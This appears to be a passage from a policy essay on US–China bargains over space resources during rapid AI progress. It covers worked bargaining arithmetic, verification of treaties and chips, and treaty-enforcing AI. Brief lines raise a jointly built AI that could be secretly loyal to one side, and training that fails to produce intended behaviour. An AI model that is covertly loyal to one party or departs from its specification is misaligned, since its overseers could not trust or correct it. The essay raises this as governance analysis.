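In a November podcast (Forethought 2026), Parrack and Davidson discuss why American launch dominance could shape a "grand bargain" between the United States and China even without a space race. If the United States could lock China out of space, China would have more to fear from a breakdown in talks and might settle for less.

They also ask whether American strength in space could offset faster industrial growth in China. If the two countries led in different areas, each would have something to sell the other. The United States could offer launches and access to good sites, and China could offer robots and factory equipment.

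MacAskill describes a broader deal, which he calls "a hard ask". China would let the United States manage the fastest period of AI progress alone. In return, the United States would promise to share power and benefits afterwards and to respect Chinese sovereignty. The two sides would track AI chips or researchers to check compliance. China would avoid the risk that the United States won the race and then dismantled the Chinese government.

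The agreement's weak point is that China would give up its own chance first and receive its reward later, when the United States was strongest. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the two countries build a joint "consensus" AI instead. Neither would have to wait for the other to keep its promise, but each would have to be sure that the system was not secretly loyal to the other.

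### A worked example

Suppose the leader offers its rival 20 percent of all space resources, and the rival must accept or fight. Assume the following:

- The rival has a 20 percent chance of winning a war.
- The winner takes everything that remains, and the loser gets nothing.
- War destroys a quarter of the resources at stake.
- If the leader breaks its promise, the rival gets nothing.
- The rival values every part of space equally, and all of it is worth 100 points.

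Fighting is worth 0.2 × 75 = 15 points to the rival. If the rival is sure the leader will keep a promise of 20 points, it accepts. If it thinks the leader is only 50 percent likely to keep the promise, the offer is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 points, so it fights. To prevent this, the leader would have to offer at least 30 points or make the rival at least 75 percent sure of getting the 20.

The answer depends on the last assumption. The table shows the same calculation for two other kinds of rival. One mainly wants to be comfortable, so it values a share at the square root of the share's size. The other mainly wants to dominate, so it values a share at the square of its size.

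| What the rival values | Certain promise | Half-believed promise | Fighting | Does it accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every part equally | 20 | 10 | 15 | Only if the promise is certain |
| The first parts most | 45 | 22 | 17 | Yes, in both cases |
| The last parts most | 4 | 2 | 11 | No, in neither case |

The arguments about pies and guaranteed shares apply to the middle row. A government that fears domination might be closer to the bottom row, where even a perfectly reliable promise of 20 percent would not be enough.

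The example also leaves out the damage a war would do to the rival at home. In the top row, the rival would accept even the half-believed promise if it expected war damage worth more than five points, and a government facing nuclear retaliation would probably expect much more. But such a government might also accept far less than 20 percent, which gives the leader less reason to make a generous offer.

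Transferring part of the rival's share early also helps the leader. If the rival received half of its share immediately and irreversibly, it would have 10 points and an even chance of getting 10 more. Its expected total would be 15 points, the same as from fighting.

### Inspection

Experience with nuclear treaties gives some grounds for confidence in inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear treaty has had no known major failures, although weaker early versions had some. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors solved one hard problem. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from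 their warheads.

That method works because warheads have physical properties that experts can measure. AI systems have no comparable property that reveals what harm they might do. A space industry falls between the two. Inspectors could check a limit on its size by weighing cargo, counting machines and measuring waste heat. But they could not easily check a promise to use the industry peacefully, because the same robots could make weapons after a software change.

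Tracking where AI chips are could help while a lunar industry still imported them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes locating a chip by timing how quickly it answers trusted servers. A signal takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so a chip that answered a server on Earth much faster than that could not be on the Moon.

Such checks detect violations but do not punish them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says an agreement also needs rules and an institution to enforce them and settle disputes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a government that prioritized verification could have minimal versions within months and more robust ones within a few years. A few years could be too long if an industrial explosion had already begun.

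A pause also becomes harder to keep as time passes. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause on frontier AI between two rivals. Cooperation can last if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the deal. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project could reach the level where the pause began sooner and leave the other side less time to respond. A ban on space mining would have the same problem, because rockets and robots would keep improving on Earth. A state that broke the ban in its tenth year could expand much faster than one that broke it in the first.

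One of Gan's results is more encouraging for the leader. A follower learns less from the leader as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than you would expect from the size of its lead. Pausing may therefore hurt the leader less than it fears.

### Giving the rival its own industry

The leader could give a rival machines at the start instead of promising it a share of the output later. The larger version of Metzger and colleagues' lunar industry needs only 41 tonnes of equipment, so the leader could deliver the rival's machines with its own. If it landed 33 tonnes for itself and 8 for the rival at the same time, the rival would have about 20 percent of the equipment. The rival would keep that share without further transfers from the leader as long as both industries grew at the same rate.

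Equal growth would probably require equally capable AI. Suppose the leader's industry doubled every 12 months and the rival's every 14. After ten years, the rival's share would have fallen from 20 percent to less than 9 percent. The leader would therefore have to share its best software as well, and might then lose the lead that gave it bargaining power.

Having its own industry would also help the rival enforce the agreement. In the top row of the worked example, fighting becomes worth 20 points to the rival once its chance of winning reaches about 27 percent. From then on, the leader could not cut the rival's share without making war the rival's better choice. The leader might refuse for this reason, because a rival strong enough to enforce a 20 percent share might soon ask for 30.

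### Staying vulnerable to each other

Two states can also make their promises believable by leaving themselves open to retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to strict limits on missile defences, so that each could still destroy the other after being attacked. The leader in space could give up interceptors in orbit, or place its power plants beside its rival's, where an attack on one would endanger both.

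The leading state could also keep its lunar factories dependent on chips from Earth. Forethought's list of projects includes regulations and export controls on the technology needed for self-replication. Controls used this way would preserve rivals' leverage over an industry that is only 99 percent self-sufficient, but only if inspectors could prevent the leader from stockpiling chips.

These arrangements last only while both sides want them. The United States left the missile-defence treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice.

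Expanding in small steps would give each side less to gain by cheating. MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain amount of new power generation each year and invite China to do the same. Each side could check the other before continuing, and a side that cheated would lose the benefits of future cooperation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* also describes enforcement that would rely partly on "iterated growth". In space, each round might allow both sides' industries to double once. For this to work, each round would have to be shorter than the time a cheat needed to gain a decisive lead.

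### Machines that enforce treaties

AI could in theory remove the need for trust. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two countries verifiably restricting their automated armies so that neither side could break a treaty, or handing enforcement to independent "treaty bots". A treaty bot for space might control part of each side's launch capacity and give the rival access to the leader's factories if the leader stopped sharing.

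Nobody has built such a system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit to using powerful AI with restraint, for example by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its models should behave. But current training methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour, and countries still lack reliable ways to prove to one another what their AI systems will do. A rival would also need to know that the system it inspected was the one controlling the factories.

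Reliable enforcement would also create dangers. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that AI systems able to make firm commitments could enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave no way to back down in a crisis. A system that automatically responded to every violation might treat a software fault on the Moon as a breach and start the conflict it was meant to prevent.

### A promise to respect sovereignty

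A leading state might offer other countries independence instead of resources. Davidson writes in his Forethought essay that one reason other countries might let the United States take more than its proportionate share of space is a credible promise to respect their sovereignty, but he leaves open whether this would work.

The promise would be a smaller concession for the leader than giving away a fifth of the solar system, and a rival that mainly feared invasion might accept it. Compliance would also be easier to check in some respects, since an invasion is obvious. But a country can lose much of its independence without being invaded. As Fearon's account of Iraq and Kuwait suggests, a leader rich in energy could drive hard bargains and still honestly claim to have kept its word.

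The promise would also have to outlast the government that made it. But *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that the ability to make binding commitments could help adversaries coerce the United States into making particular ones. The paper also suggests that several countries acting together may have stronger methods available than one acting alone.

### Who could lose from a deal

A sharing agreement might give nothing to states with no leverage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a council that starts with only the United States and China and can add other states with significant power or influence over AI development. Having few parties makes decisions faster, but in a similar deal over space, two governments representing about a fifth of humanity could divide the solar system.

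Essential parts of the chip supply chain are in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, and MacAskill expects this to give these smaller countries substantial bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. They could use it to demand a place in the agreement, but that power would last only until lunar factories made their own chips.

An early deal could also lock in a bad division for a very long time, since today's governments know little about what the resources will be worth or who will need them. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* mentions ways to cancel agreements that were clearly misconceived when they were made. But every way to cancel a deal makes it less reassuring. A rival with no other protection would want a deal that the leader could not cancel, even if both might come to regret it.

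Negotiations could even speed up the race. Davies, Francois and Polanco (2026), in *The Political Economy of Subsidizing Space Commerce*, model two governments that expect to sign a treaty dividing space resources. Before the talks, each decides how much to subsidise "gunships", which stand for any means its companies could use to take resources from the other's. The treaty then bans gunships and gives the leader a share of

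φ = g/(g + g*) + [αm* − (1 − α)m]/c

Here g and g* are the fleets that the leader and its rival would build without a treaty, m and m* are the costs of those fleets, c is the value of all the resources, and α is the leader's bargaining strength. Suppose the two bargain equally well, costs rise with the square of fleet size, and the same fleet costs the rival four times as much as it costs the leader. The leader would then build twice as many gunships as its rival, so the treaty gives it two-thirds of the resources. Without a treaty, the two fleets would together cost four-ninths of the resources' value.

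Both governments in the model therefore offer subsidies even though they expect to ban the weapons. The promise is enough in the model because they reach a treaty before anyone builds weapons. Real governments would probably have to build something to be convincing, and could end up with fleets and no treaty. The model also assumes that both sides keep the agreement, so it may overstate what the weaker side would get.

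Current policy suggests that the states best placed to lead are not preparing to share. Esther Brimmer of the Council on Foreign Relations says the national space policy that the White House announced in December 2025 reasserts its aim of American dominance in space. *Space security governance* (Raju 2026) reports that several countries sped up their pursuit of offensive and defensive space capabilities in 2025.

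Whether the leader should share depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to go to war. In the worked example, sharing gives the leader 80 points, war gives it 60 on average, and taking everything without resistance gives it 100. It should offer the 20 percent only if it thinks the chance of war would otherwise be greater than one in two. If war would also do 60 points of damage to the leader at home, it should share if it thinks that chance is greater than one in five. But a war that destructive would hurt the rival too, so the leader might not believe that its rival would start one.
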